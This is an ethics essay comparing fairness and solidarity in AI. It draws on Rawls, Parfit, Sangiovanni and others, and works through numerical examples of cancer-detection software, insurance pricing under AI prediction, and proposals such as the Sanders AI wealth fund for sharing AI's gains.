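Brusseau holds that fairness and solidarity rest on different kinds of reasons. He argues that when the aim is to help the people who are worst off, applying the same rules to everyone is "either irrelevant or counterproductive".

*Fraternity and Equality* (Cupit, 2013) cites a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit that strengthens this argument. Egalitarians object when one person has less than another, while prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, however anyone else is doing. If software detects only 60% of cancers in one group of patients, a prioritarian has the same reason to help those patients whether it detects 90% or 60% in another group. Fairness in Broome's sense is comparative, so if the software detects 60% of cancers in every group, no patient can complain of unfairness. Priority therefore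 can't be the same as comparative fairness.

This supports only half of Brusseau's position, because it doesn't show that priority is solidarity. An official can follow a prioritarian rule without feeling a bond with any patient or giving anything up. Such a rule also depends on more than one service. The definition in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, gives extra weight to people whose lifetime well-being is low, so the wealthy visitor to Copenhagen would get no priority.

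If Brusseau is right, a good edge case should reveal which of the two principles someone holds.

### Beauvoir's town

Brusseau's account of solidarity combines two rules. He takes the first, to help the worst off most, from Rawls. He takes the second, to serve nobody until everyone can be served equally, from Simone de Beauvoir's play *Who Shall Die?* (*Les bouches inutiles*, 1945).

In Brusseau's example, the besieged citizens could have given their remaining food to "perhaps the hungriest or weakest", as the first rule recommends. They reject priority for the worst off by attacking the enemy together instead, yet Brusseau uses them to illustrate solidarity in its strongest form.

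He then applies the town's reasoning to the skin cancer software and suggests, purely as a thought experiment, that nobody should use it until it works equally well for everyone. He concedes that pure solidarity is impossible in practice, because a medical device has to work for one person before it can work for all.

The comparison is also weak because Beauvoir's citizens choose their sacrifice together, whereas a hospital that withholds working software from patients with lighter skin imposes the sacrifice on them. The patients might have agreed to it, but the hospital's decision does not express any solidarity on their part.

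### Levelling down

The two rules can recommend opposite choices. In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients are equally well off and each have 1,000 cancers a year. A hospital's current system detects 90% of cancers in Group A and 60% in Group B. The hospital could close the gap by making the system worse for Group A, or it could buy a new system that is better for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Cancers detected | Gap |
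|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present system | 90% | 60% | 1,500 | 30 points |
| Levelled-down system | 60% | 60% | 1,200 | 0 points |
| New system | 92% | 70% | 1,620 | 22 points |

Under the rule that nobody gets service until everyone gets it equally, the hospital must choose 60% and 60%. Switching the system off would also satisfy the rule. Under priority, the hospital should choose 92% and 70%, because Group B does best with the new system. A team told only to "leave nobody behind" could defend either choice.

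Levelling down from the present system would mean missing 300 more cancers in Group A and finding no more in Group B. Anyone who values equality for its own sake must still say the result is better in one respect. What Parfit called the levelling-down objection is that a change cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

Broome can accept this, because on his view the levelled-down system can be fairer and still be the wrong choice. Cupit goes further and doubts that unfairness in itself matters much. He imagines a brother and sister who are each due and receive 20 units of some good. Another 10 units become available, but only the brother can have them. If he takes them, the outcome is less fair, but Cupit sees little wrong with it. Parents often ignore their children's complaints of unfairness for the same reason, since the complaints may be correct but matter less than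 the children think.

That reply works best when everyone has already received what they are due, as the brother and sister have. It is less convincing when the system misses a Group B patient's cancer. Prioritarians avoid the objection, since they see nothing good in a change that helps nobody.

One could also defend levelling down on the practical ground that it might push a manufacturer to improve its product. Suppose the hospital used the levelled-down system for a year, and this led the manufacturer to supply a new system that it would not otherwise have built. The hospital would lose 300 detections that year, then gain 120 a year with the new system compared with the present one, so it would make up the loss in two and a half years. But this defends levelling down as a way to help patients, mostly those in Group B, and does not depend on equality having value in itself.

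### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or other advantages. He assumes that they have little or no concern for one another's interests. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to everyone's advantage and the better positions are open to all.

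Rawls interprets "everyone's advantage" through the difference principle. Under this principle, the better prospects of people at the top are unjust unless they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. High pay for entrepreneurs is just, for example, if unskilled workers would be worse off without it because the economy would be less productive. He does not say that this is true of any actual economy.

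Rawls starts from the common belief that children with the same talent and willingness to work should have the same chances whatever class they are born into. He argues that if class should not determine how people's lives go, neither should talent, because nobody deserves to be born talented either. He would not try to even out people's abilities, but would let talented people profit from their luck only on terms that also help the less lucky.

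Rawls's argument for giving priority to the worst off is about fairness, because it concerns the terms on which people can reasonably ask others to cooperate. The worst off can accept the inequalities this priority allows because they would have even less without them. The better off might complain that they could have more under other rules. Rawls answers that their well-being depends on everyone's cooperation, and that they can't expect others to cooperate willingly on unreasonable terms.

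Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, rejects the later version of this argument in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*. Many unequal divisions would leave everyone better off than an equal one. Otsuka argues that Rawls's case depends on taking these divisions in a sequence that Rawls cannot justify. If Otsuka is right, the difference principle needs another defence, which might still appeal to fairness.

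Brusseau summarises Rawls as saying that the greatest benefit must always go to the least advantaged, but Rawls's difference principle does not require this. If a hospital raised detection from 60% to 92% for Group A and from 60% to 70% for Group B, Group A would gain more and end up better served. The principle would still allow the change if no available system would do more for Group B.

Rawls's principles also apply to the main institutions of a society, and he says they are not meant for small-scale situations. "Lifeboat" cases, he adds, pose a different sort of problem, and a besieged town is much like a lifeboat. By the least advantaged he means roughly the class of unskilled workers, not whoever fares worst under a particular system. He says that people judging the criminal law need not take the point of view of a typical convicted felon. This gives little support to Brusseau's reading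 of COMPAS, which looks for the worst off among defendants.

Applying the difference principle to one AI system at a time could even harm the least advantaged. A hospital that always worked to improve detection for the group with the lowest detection rate might spend money on wealthy visitors who speak a rare language instead of on a clinic in a poor district.

### Fraternity

Rawls also presents the difference principle as an interpretation of fraternity, from the French revolutionary slogan "liberty, equality, fraternity". People usually associate fraternity with civic friendship and solidarity, but he objects that these feelings impose "no definite requirement". The difference principle adds a definite requirement, that people not want greater advantages unless these also benefit those who have less. He compares this to an ideal family, whose members do not wish to gain unless the others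 gain too.

Strangers who care little about each other would choose priority for the worst off to protect themselves, and members of a family would choose it out of affection. Brusseau could use this as evidence that fairness and solidarity are different reasons for the same action.

But the two defences may support slightly different rules. Cupit distinguishes two versions of the difference principle. A strict version forbids any inequality that does not help people who have less. A "lexical" version first makes the worst off as well off as possible, then the next worst off, and so on. If a hospital could raise detection from 90% to 92% for Group A while Group B stayed at 60%, the strict version would forbid it and the lexical version would allow it.

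Rawls's account of fraternity fits the strict version, but Cupit thinks that people who did not know their own place in society would presumably prefer the lexical version. They would gain from it if they were in Group A and lose nothing if they were in Group B.

The strict version also leads to levelling down. If the hospital could choose only between 90% and 60% or 60% and 60%, it would have to choose the second, because the extra detection in Group A does nothing for Group B. Pomona College's course notes point out that this conflicts with efficiency, since some people lose and nobody gains. Rawls believed the difference principle was compatible with efficiency, but according to Cupit, he mostly avoided the problem by assuming that different groups' prospects rise and fall together. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because adding more images of lighter skin might improve detection for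 lighter-skinned patients and change nothing for anyone else.

Cupit thinks fraternity allows more inequality than the strict difference principle does. Suppose a brother who is already better off than his sister could gain something she cannot share. He may hesitate, but a loving sister would want him to have it, and her saying so would affirm their bond. Fraternity may even permit her to make a small sacrifice so that he can gain a lot, which both versions of the difference principle forbid. On this view, fraternity does not require priority for the worst off. The example depends on the sister's affection, though, and patients in Group B are less likely to feel that way about patients in Group A.

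### A wider idea of fairness in AI

Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, apply Rawls's ideas to medical AI. They object that writers on the subject mostly equate fairness with removing the biases that lead to discrimination. They think fairness also requires equal opportunity in Rawls's sense, the difference principle, and a "right to justification", an idea from the philosopher Rainer Forst. This right would let patients learn which data and correlations led to a decision, and challenge it. All these requirements rest on respect for each person as an equal.

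They use smoking to show why removing bias may not be enough. A system that ranks applicants for subsidised care might leave out race and other sensitive details but count smoking against applicants. Smoking is especially common among Americans who live in harsh conditions, so this rule would lower the ranking of people who already have poor access to care.

Giovanola and Tiribelli would keep details such as age and race in the system and use them to find people who may need extra help. The system would then offer that help to those who ask. An elderly applicant, for example, might need help with an online form, or might manage well without it and dislike being labelled vulnerable.

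Their reason for including the difference principle is that an opportunity is of little value to people who can't use it, so the least advantaged need special attention. This is a good argument for unequal help but a weaker one for priority in general, because it gives no reason to keep putting people first once they have enough help to use an opportunity.

Van Nood and Yeomans (2021) also want an account of fairness that goes beyond Aristotle's. In *Fairness as Equal Concession*, they reviewed philosophical work and research on fair AI and concluded that "treat like cases alike" is an unsuitable conception of fairness.

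If priority is a kind of fairness, part of Brusseau's puzzle is about words. Two engineers who follow the same priority rule for the same reason will decide every case the same way, even if one calls the rule "solidarity" and the other calls it "fairness". The real disagreement is between priority and proportional fairness. An engineer who divides screening appointments by risk disagrees with one who gives them first to people with the least access to care, even if both say they are being fair.

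### Solidarity as a relationship

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes solidarity *among* the members of a group from solidarity *with* someone outside it. Solidarity with others can be one-sided, as when a person sends money to earthquake victims and expects nothing back. Brusseau's principle is closest to this kind. Sangiovanni, who co-wrote the entry, doesn't count one-sided help as solidarity because he sees no difference between it and charity or humanitarian aid.

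Sangiovanni's *Solidarity* (2023) defines solidarity as a form of joint action among people who identify with one another because of a shared cause, role, condition, experience or way of life. Each intends to do their part in overcoming serious adversity by pursuing a common goal. They do not override one another's wishes, and they commit to sharing one another's fate in matters that affect the goal. They also trust each other to do all this. Beauvoir's citizens seem to meet these conditions, so the town is a better example of Sangiovanni's solidarity than of priority.

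A patients' association that collected scans and kept working until a system could diagnose all its members would also meet the conditions, but patients who separately signed a form to donate their scans would not. Prainsack and Buyx require only a recognised similarity and a willingness to accept burdens, so a patient who donated scans for the sake of others with the same disease could qualify without acting jointly with anyone.

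Catharina Rudschies combines several theories into an account with five elements:

- a relationship between people
- something that connects them, such as a shared goal or dependence on one another
- awareness of that connection
- a motive to act on it, such as mutual recognition of one another's rights and contributions
- a duty to bear costs for one another

Only the duty to bear burdens concerns distribution, because better-off members of the group may have to carry more of them. Rudschies finds it hard to apply the first three elements to the design of AI. Software can't be in solidarity with anyone, so the people who build and use it would have to be. But developers often don't know whom a system will affect, and users may not see themselves as part of a group with the developers. She therefore suggests that designers treat solidarity as a perspective to guide their decisions. Fairness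 also requires much of what that perspective requires, such as a just distribution of benefits and harms.

The strongest evidence that solidarity differs from priority for the worst off is that each can exist without the other. Van Parijs (2021), in *European Values*, describes solidarity as helping someone because they are "one of us" and we could have been in their place. People can feel this about others who are not badly off. Solidarity within an ethnic group may help a member get the top job, and wealthy people can show solidarity in protecting their privileges. Patients of an expensive private clinic might likewise show solidarity by pooling their scans to train an AI system for themselves. An official who follows a prioritarian rule without feeling any bond shows priority without solidarity. Van Parijs denies that the idea of solidarity has any built-in link to limiting inequality,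 though he notes that the political philosopher David Miller disagrees.

Sangiovanni's definition also leaves out some cases that many people would call solidarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the French philosopher Simone Weil, who as a girl gave up sugar because soldiers at the front had none. She was not acting jointly with the soldiers. Similarly, if people protest against the closure of a refugee camp and the refugees don't know about the protest, his account implies that the protesters are in solidarity with one another but not with the refugees.

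The philosopher Avery Kolers takes nearly the opposite view, that solidarity is always one-sided and means deferring to another group. A heterosexual person who supports same-sex marriage out of solidarity does so because gay people have made it their goal. Copenhagen's emergency service would similarly show solidarity with Polish speakers by letting them decide what help they needed. If they preferred interpreters to better software, solidarity would mean paying for interpreters. Deferring to people is different from ranking them by how little they have, so Kolers's solidarity does not amount to priority for the worst off either.

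Some critics say that philosophers don't need a separate theory of solidarity, because its requirements reduce to those of justice, fairness or equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an account of solidarity can be useful even if some more general moral principle explains what solidarity requires. Sangiovanni also denies that the question is just about how people use a word. He compares his work to the study of what law is, which is about a social practice and not the definition of "law" in English.

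If solidarity is a relationship, it is easy to distinguish from fairness in principle, but detection rates alone are not enough to tell the two apart. A hospital might move to detection rates of 92% and 70% because patients in Group B had a claim to better care, or because patients in Group A had raised money for them.

### Solidarity as a motive for justice

If solidarity is a relationship, it can also work together with fairness by giving people a reason to provide what others are owed in fairness. Rudschies cites this idea from Rob Houtepen and Ruud ter Meulen, who think solidarity can motivate people to act justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that people often fail to act on general duties because they have other projects and find it hard to coordinate with strangers, and that commitment to a particular group can help with both problems.

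Van Parijs finds some support for this in the history of welfare states. He argues that their most just institutions came largely from turning informal solidarity into legal rights and duties. These duties go beyond insurance because some people can expect from the start to pay in more than they get back. But he doesn't think solidarity was enough on its own, because the people who stood to benefit also had to campaign for these institutions, partly out of self-interest.

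Solidarity is a less dependable motive when people do not identify with those who need help. Van Parijs thinks cultural diversity makes this more likely, partly because people disagree about what counts as misfortune and who is responsible for it. This is a particular problem for AI because the people a system serves worst may be minorities with whom most users feel little connection. If a hospital improved its software only when other patients felt a bond with those the software served badly, it might never make the improvements they need.

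For this reason Van Parijs wants institutions to appeal to fairness as well. His example is a basic income for every resident of the European Union. Much of Europe's wealth comes from past investment and invention that nobody now earning a living can take credit for, so he argues that everyone should get an equal share of some of it. People who accept that argument could support the payment without identifying with those who receive it.

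## How do the two principles differ over who pays and who gains?

Under proportional fairness, people pay for the costs they cause and gain in proportion to what they contribute. Under solidarity as mutual support, a group shares costs and gains even if some members caused more of the costs or did less to produce the gains. The two principles have long been rival ways to set insurance premiums. A similar argument has begun over the money AI companies make.

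### Two ways to set a premium

Under actuarial fairness, each person pays a premium equal to their own expected loss, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability, given what the insurer knows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under the solidarity rule, everyone pays the same premium, equal to the average expected loss of the whole pool.

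Suppose 100 people each face a possible loss of 10,000. Each year, 90 of them have a 1% chance of suffering it and the other 10 have a 10% chance. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| | Each of 90 low-risk members | Each of 10 high-risk members | Total collected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actuarial fairness | 100 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Solidarity | 190 | 190 | 19,000 |

Premiums under both rules cover the expected claims. Under the solidarity rule, each low-risk member pays 90 more than their expected loss and each high-risk member pays 810 less, so 8,100 a year passes from the low-risk group to the high-risk group.

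Actuarial premiums fit Aristotle's formula because a person with ten times the risk pays ten times the premium (1,000 for a 10% risk, compared with 100 for a 1% risk). But the formula applies only if risk is the difference that ought to count, which supporters of equal premiums can deny.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, define both premiums as averages. Let *Y* be a person's loss, *D* the sensitive details about that person, such as race or gender, and *X* the other details the insurer uses. Then:

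actuarial premium = E[*Y* | *X*, *D*]

solidarity premium = E[*Y* | *X*]

The first premium is the average loss among people who share both *X* and *D*, and the second, the solidarity premium, is the average among people who share *X*. If *X* includes a driver's accident record, a driver with three accidents pays more than one with none, even under the solidarity rule. Someone therefore has to decide which details count as sensitive. Once that is decided, the solidarity premium charges the same to people who are alike in every way that counts, as fairness also requires.

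Zhang and colleagues also define a compromise. Premiums are α-fair if, among people with the same *X*, the lowest premium is at least α times the highest. With α at 0.5 and premiums that just cover the expected claims, the low-risk members in the example would pay about 173 and the high-risk members about 345. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public prefers some subsidy, with premiums that still broadly reflect risk.

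*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of solidarity in insurance. Chance solidarity means that people with the same risk share the cost of bad luck. All insurance does this, even when low-risk members pay 100 and high-risk members pay 1,000. Risk solidarity means that low-risk members subsidise high-risk ones, as when everyone pays 190. Income solidarity means that people with little money are subsidised, so it is the closest of the three to solidarity as priority.

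An equal premium can work against people with little money. If one of the ninety is a cleaner and one of the ten is a surgeon, the cleaner pays 90 extra and the surgeon saves 810. An equal premium is a form of mutual support, but it does not give priority to the worst off.

### How prediction splits a pool

When an insurer can't tell its high-risk members from its low-risk ones, the two rules give the same premium. Given what the insurer knows, each member's expected loss is 190, so 190 is also the actuarially fair premium. An AI model that predicts who is high-risk changes the actuarially fair premiums without changing anyone's risk.

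Suppose a model flags 80% of high-risk members and 10% of the other members, and the insurer knows nothing else about any of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-risk members | 8 | 2 |
| Low-risk members | 9 | 81 |
| Expected claims | 8,900 | 10,100 |
| Actuarially fair premium | about 524 | about 122 |

Nine low-risk members now pay 524, although they would pay 100 if the insurer knew their true risk. Two high-risk members pay 122 instead of 1,000. All these premiums are actuarially fair because each equals the average loss among people who look the same to the insurer. A better model would correct both mistakes and remove more of the subsidy.

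*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined the effects of AI on personal finance. As Garlick reports in *Can AI really weaken traditional risk pooling?*, the review records concerns that AI pricing could weaken the subsidies between customers. Adam Pichon of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which supplies data and analysis to insurers, told Garlick that this was unlikely to go very far. Models can divide customers only as finely as the data allow, and a large proportion of claims are random, so insurers will always pool some risk.

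Pichon is right about randomness, but randomness preserves only chance solidarity. Even a model that sorted all 100 members correctly could not predict which of the ninety would suffer a loss, so the ninety would still share that risk among themselves. But they would no longer pay towards the claims of the other ten, and the whole subsidy of 8,100 would disappear.

### When low-risk members can leave

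An equal premium is hard to maintain if a competitor can identify the low-risk members and offer them cover for 100. If thirty of the ninety leave, the premium for everyone else rises from 190 to about 229. If sixty leave, it rises to 325, and if all ninety leave, the remaining ten pay 1,000. Donahue and Barocas (2021) describe this "death spiral" in *Better Together?* and add that it has been less of a threat in practice than in theory.

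Low-risk members may have a reason to stay, because larger pools are cheaper to insure. An insurer that collects only the expected claims will run short in about half of all years, on Donahue and Barocas's simple model, so it also needs a safety margin:

total premiums = *V* × (*m* + *b*√*v*)

Here *V* is the size of each loss, *m* the expected number of losses, *v* the variance of that number, and *b* a constant that depends on how safe the insurer must be. As a pool grows, its expected losses grow faster than its margin, so the margin per person falls.

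The table applies this formula to a pool of 10,000 people in the same proportions as before, 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk. With *b* set at 2.33, the insurer runs short about one year in a hundred.

| | Low-risk premium | High-risk premium | Total collected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate pools | 124 | 1,221 | 2,340,000 |
| One pool, equal premiums | 221 | 221 | 2,211,000 |
| One pool, with the saving going to high-risk members | 124 | 1,092 | 2,211,000 |

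Combining the pools saves about 129,000. If all of that goes to the high-risk members, their premium falls by 129 and the low-risk members pay no more than they would on their own. Donahue and Barocas construct a pricing scheme on this principle, giving high-risk members the largest subsidy possible without driving low-risk members away. They also show that an equal premium can be cheaper for both groups than separate pools, but in this example the groups' risks differ too much for that.

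The subsidy of 129 does not depend on solidarity, since it costs the low-risk members nothing. A larger subsidy would cost them something, so they must either be willing to pay it or have no cheaper alternative, for example because the law requires everyone to join the same scheme.

### What studies of pricing models found

More accurate predictions do not always help an insurer attract low-risk customers. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared generalised linear models, a standard statistical method in insurance, with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost predicted losses more accurately, but its prices tended to attract higher-risk customers on both datasets, while the linear models tended to attract lower-risk ones.

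In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. At every insurer, people in mostly minority zip codes paid more than people in white zip codes with comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. However, the standard formula for detecting proxy discrimination, in which a permitted detail stands in for a forbidden one, flagged none of the insurers. Huang and Hooker consider that formula incorrect and propose a replacement.

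If the risks really are comparable, those prices break both rules. Under actuarial fairness, an insurer can justify charging 1,000 to someone whose expected loss is 1,000, but not charging two people different premiums for the same risk. Mills similarly warns that prices could rise for some customers because a model has found patterns linked to disadvantage rather than legitimate risk.

### The EU rules on life and health insurance

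The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, these include systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The stricter rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reports that an amendment adopted in June 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The Dutch Association of Insurers tells its members that the rules have been postponed, not cancelled.

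Before the amendment passed, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that the proposals could let insurers charge people more because of their predicted health, without their knowledge or consent (Euronews, 2025).

The Act also requires insurers to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights. Insurance Europe, the industry's lobby group, has suggested removing this requirement because it overlaps with data protection rules.

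The high-risk rules do not require either of the two premiums. A life insurer could comply with all the rules and still charge some customers 100 and others 1,000. Other laws restrict which differences between customers an insurer can use to set prices. Zhang and colleagues mention an EU directive that forbids life insurers from basing prices on gender.

On 10 July 2026, EIOPA wrote to the European Commission about removing two older kinds of statistical model from the high-risk class: generalised linear models and a more flexible version, generalised additive models (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe supports the change, arguing that these models are well established and transparent, and that the high-risk class was meant for opaque and autonomous systems (AAE, 2026).

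This is a good argument if the main concern is that customers can't find out why they pay what they do. It doesn't address the loss of subsidies, because a simple, transparent formula can charge ten people 1,000 as easily as a neural network can.

### Why ban genetic data?

Fairness and solidarity can both support a ban on genetic data in health insurance. Suppose a gene variant makes the ten high-risk members more likely to fall ill. If the law forbids the insurer to use genetic data, and the insurer has no other way to identify these members, everyone pays 190.

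One supporter of the ban may think that people should pay more only for risks they are responsible for, so it is unfair to charge carriers of the variant more for a risk they did not choose. Another may think that members of a health insurance scheme have a duty to share one another's risks, whatever their cause.

Writers on insurance often don't separate mutual support from responsibility. *That's Not Fair* (2025), for example, describes "solidarity fairness" as pooling premiums to ease misfortunes that people suffer through no fault of their own. This definition combines a form of mutual support, the pooling, with a judgment about responsibility, whether someone is at fault.

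Donahue and Barocas discuss a driver who can afford only an old car, which is more likely to be a total loss after an accident. They suggest that the insurer should perhaps not charge her more for this, because she has limited control over her income, but could justifiably charge her more if her risk came from reckless driving. They present this as a solidaristic view, but it could equally be proportional fairness, with responsibility instead of risk as the difference that justifies charging people differently.

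The two reasons could lead to different conclusions if the ten high-risk members were mountaineers who knew the danger, rather than people with a gene variant. The supporter who objected to charging for unchosen risk would have no reason to object if they paid 1,000. The supporter who believes in sharing risks might still want everyone to pay 190, much as a lifeboat crew will rescue a sailor who ignored the weather forecast.

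Mutual support can have conditions, though. Members who accept one another's burdens might reasonably expect everyone to avoid needless risks. Insurers also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear the cost. Even a close-knit group might therefore ask its mountaineers to pay extra.

A foreign student who carries the gene variant but is not a member of the scheme might apply for a year's cover. She did not choose her risk any more than anyone else did, so the first supporter has the same reason to charge her 190. The second supporter must first decide whether she belongs to the group that shares its risks.

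Real risks are rarely so clearly chosen or unchosen. Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of smoking. An insurer that charges smokers more may be charging some of them for the harsh conditions they live in.

AI also makes a ban on one kind of data less effective. A model without genetic data might still identify many of the ten carriers from their prescriptions or their relatives' illnesses. If it did so as accurately as the model in the earlier example, premiums would return to 524 and 122 despite the ban. Both supporters would then have reason to want a limit on the premiums themselves.

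### Luengo-Oroz's proposal

Luengo-Oroz applies solidarity in AI to both burdens and gains. In the longer version of his article, he gives the example of a health insurer that refuses to cover someone because a trustworthy AI system has predicted a deadly cancer. Even if the prediction is accurate, the refusal leaves that person to bear the whole cost.

He proposes sharing the gains with individuals by paying them royalties. A doctor who helped train a diagnostic system would receive a payment each time it made a diagnosis, and writers would be paid when a system trained on their texts produced new ones. For society as a whole, he suggests a tax on robots or automation, and AI models that anyone can use for free, such as climate models for farmers. Countries would also help one another in AI emergencies, for example if thousands of fake videos of ethnic violence spread on election day.

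The proposal also includes assessing the long-term effects of AI systems before anyone builds or deploys them. Luengo-Oroz worries that automation could create a class of people whose work nobody needs. The shorter published version, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019), leaves out this prediction but still calls for a global safety net.

He calls all of this solidarity, but the royalties look more like proportional fairness because they repay people for what they supplied. A doctor who labelled 1,000 scans would presumably earn more than one who labelled ten, and a cleaner who supplied no data and then lost her job to a robot would earn nothing. The tax and the free models could help her because they don't depend on contributions. If the main fear is that some people will have no place in the economy, royalties may not reach many of the people who most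 need help.

### Data solidarity

Barbara Prainsack, co-author of *What is Solidarity?*, has developed the idea of data solidarity with other colleagues, mainly for health data. They would judge each use of data by its benefit to the public and its risk. Useful, low-risk projects would face fewer obstacles, people harmed by a use of data would get help, and companies would return some of their profits to the public. The public would receive this share because it bears the risks and costs of collecting data, even though any one product uses only some people's data.

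Suppose a company agrees to pay 100,000 a year to train a diagnostic system on 10,000 scans. The scans come from 8,000 patients in a region with 100,000 residents. A royalty of 10 per scan would pay 30 a year to a patient with three scans and nothing to the 92,000 residents with none. An equal dividend would pay every resident 1 a year. Under data solidarity, the region might spend the money on a clinic that anyone could use. If it built the clinic in the district with the fewest doctors, it would also be acting on solidarity as priority.

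### A public share in AI companies

The most detailed recent proposal for sharing AI's gains is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Congress on 18 June 2026. The biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI (Fortune, 2026).

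The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5% would come to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Sanders hopes the fund could eventually help guarantee everyone health care, education and housing.

Sanders argues that AI is built on knowledge that belongs to all of humanity and on what tens of millions of people have created. This is a reason to pay those contributors, many of whom would live outside the United States, but the fund would pay everyone in the country. If the same $350 billion were split equally among, say, 50 million contributors, each would get $7,000 and most Americans would get nothing. Sanders's other argument, that the public should share in wealth generated by a public resource, fits the payments better because it treats everyone in the country as a part-owner.

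Who pays under the bill also doesn't depend on what each company owes. A large company that had licensed every text it trained on would lose half its stock, while a small one that had copied everything without permission would lose nothing. That would be odd if the tax were a payment for data, but it makes more sense if the companies with the most should contribute the most.

Under the bill, AI companies would share their gains with the public, but unlike the Roman obligation *in solidum*, the bill would not make the public liable for the companies' debts. Sanders's office says that if AI companies fell in value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. People would get smaller dividends but would never have to pay anything in.

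OpenAI has also proposed a fund. In the introduction to *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company says it wants advanced AI to benefit everyone. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes a Public Wealth Fund that would include every citizen, even those with no money in financial markets. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains might otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself. People would benefit because they are citizens, not because they contributed, so an immigrant whose writing helped train OpenAI's models could be left out.

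### Who is paid if they contributed nothing?

People who contributed nothing get no royalties, but they can still receive a payment based on membership or need. The table compares royalties with the dividend from Sanders's fund and with a hypothetical worldwide fund that pays only the poorest.

| | Royalties | Sanders's fund | Fund for the world's poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-paid novelist in Lagos whose books trained a model | Yes | No | No |
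| A wealthy programmer in California whose code trained a model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A baby born last week to a middle-class family in Ohio | No | Yes | No |
| A destitute farmer in Malawi who has never been online | No | No | Yes |

Only the first column is based on contributions. The second is based on membership of a country, so it is closer to solidarity as mutual support, although a legal right to a dividend does not show that its funders feel any bond with its recipients. The third is solidarity as priority.

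Fairness might still support a payment to the baby. Van Parijs's argument about the proceeds of past invention can extend to AI models, which depend on languages, mathematics and science that people developed over centuries. If no living person has a special claim to what that inheritance earns, everyone may have an equal claim to it, including people who contributed nothing.

But this argument does not justify paying only Americans. A baby in Ohio has no better claim to the value of Euclid's geometry than a farmer in Malawi. Someone who would pay the baby but not the farmer needs another reason, such as a bond between Americans or the practical limits of what Congress can do.

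It also helps to imagine an AI company that has already paid every writer, programmer and doctor whose work it used, at a price they all accepted. If the company owes the public nothing more, the case for sharing its profits was based on people's contributions. If it should still help pay $1,000 a year to everyone in the country, the reason must be something else, such as membership, need or an equal claim to what earlier generations left behind.

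## Can a choice between the two principles be justified?

A government that taxed AI companies could distribute the money in proportion to what people contributed to the models, or give it to those who have least. Brusseau thinks nobody can justify preferring one principle to the other. His argument gives some reason to think that neither is better in general, but it does not show that every choice between them is arbitrary, because people can often justify following one in a particular case.

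### Brusseau's argument

Brusseau reaches his conclusion in four steps:

1. Fairness answers to equality. All that counts is whether the same rules apply to everyone.
2. Solidarity answers to inclusion. All that counts is whether the people in the worst position get the most help.
3. A reason of one kind has no force for someone who accepts only the other kind, so no argument can appeal to both sides.
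4. Anyone who has to choose must therefore do so without justification.

On this view, Northpointe and ProPublica were not having a debate, because people who debate must share some assumptions. Brusseau thinks this explains why computer scientists keep adding definitions of fairness (he cites a count of 21) without settling the dispute. He compares the two principles to rain and Mondays, which sometimes coincide, and does not call them incompatible.

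The fourth step does not follow from the third. Even if no reason appeals to both principles, a reason that appeals to neither can settle what to do. Brusseau himself describes such a case, in which Copenhagen's developers chose the languages that would give the most help with limited resources. Similarly, if a clinic accepts a donation for a district with few doctors, it promises to spend the money there, and that promise justifies putting the district first.

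Brusseau could reply that the clinic would also have to justify basing its choice on the promise. But that problem would arise for every moral choice, not just for choices between fairness and solidarity.

### Conflict, measurement and comparison

Brusseau calls the two principles "incomparable", but he treats three different claims as one: that they conflict, that they share no common measure, and that nobody can compare them at all.

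Two principles conflict when following one means breaking the other. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may come across a stranger with a broken leg. Helping the stranger would mean breaking the promise, but few people would find the choice hard. A conflict between fairness and solidarity therefore doesn't show that a choice between them can't be justified.

The second claim is that no unit measures both values. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls values such as justice and mercy incommensurable for this reason. People can still compare things without a common unit, as long as they say in what respect. For example, a policy of punishing crimes in proportion to their seriousness does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

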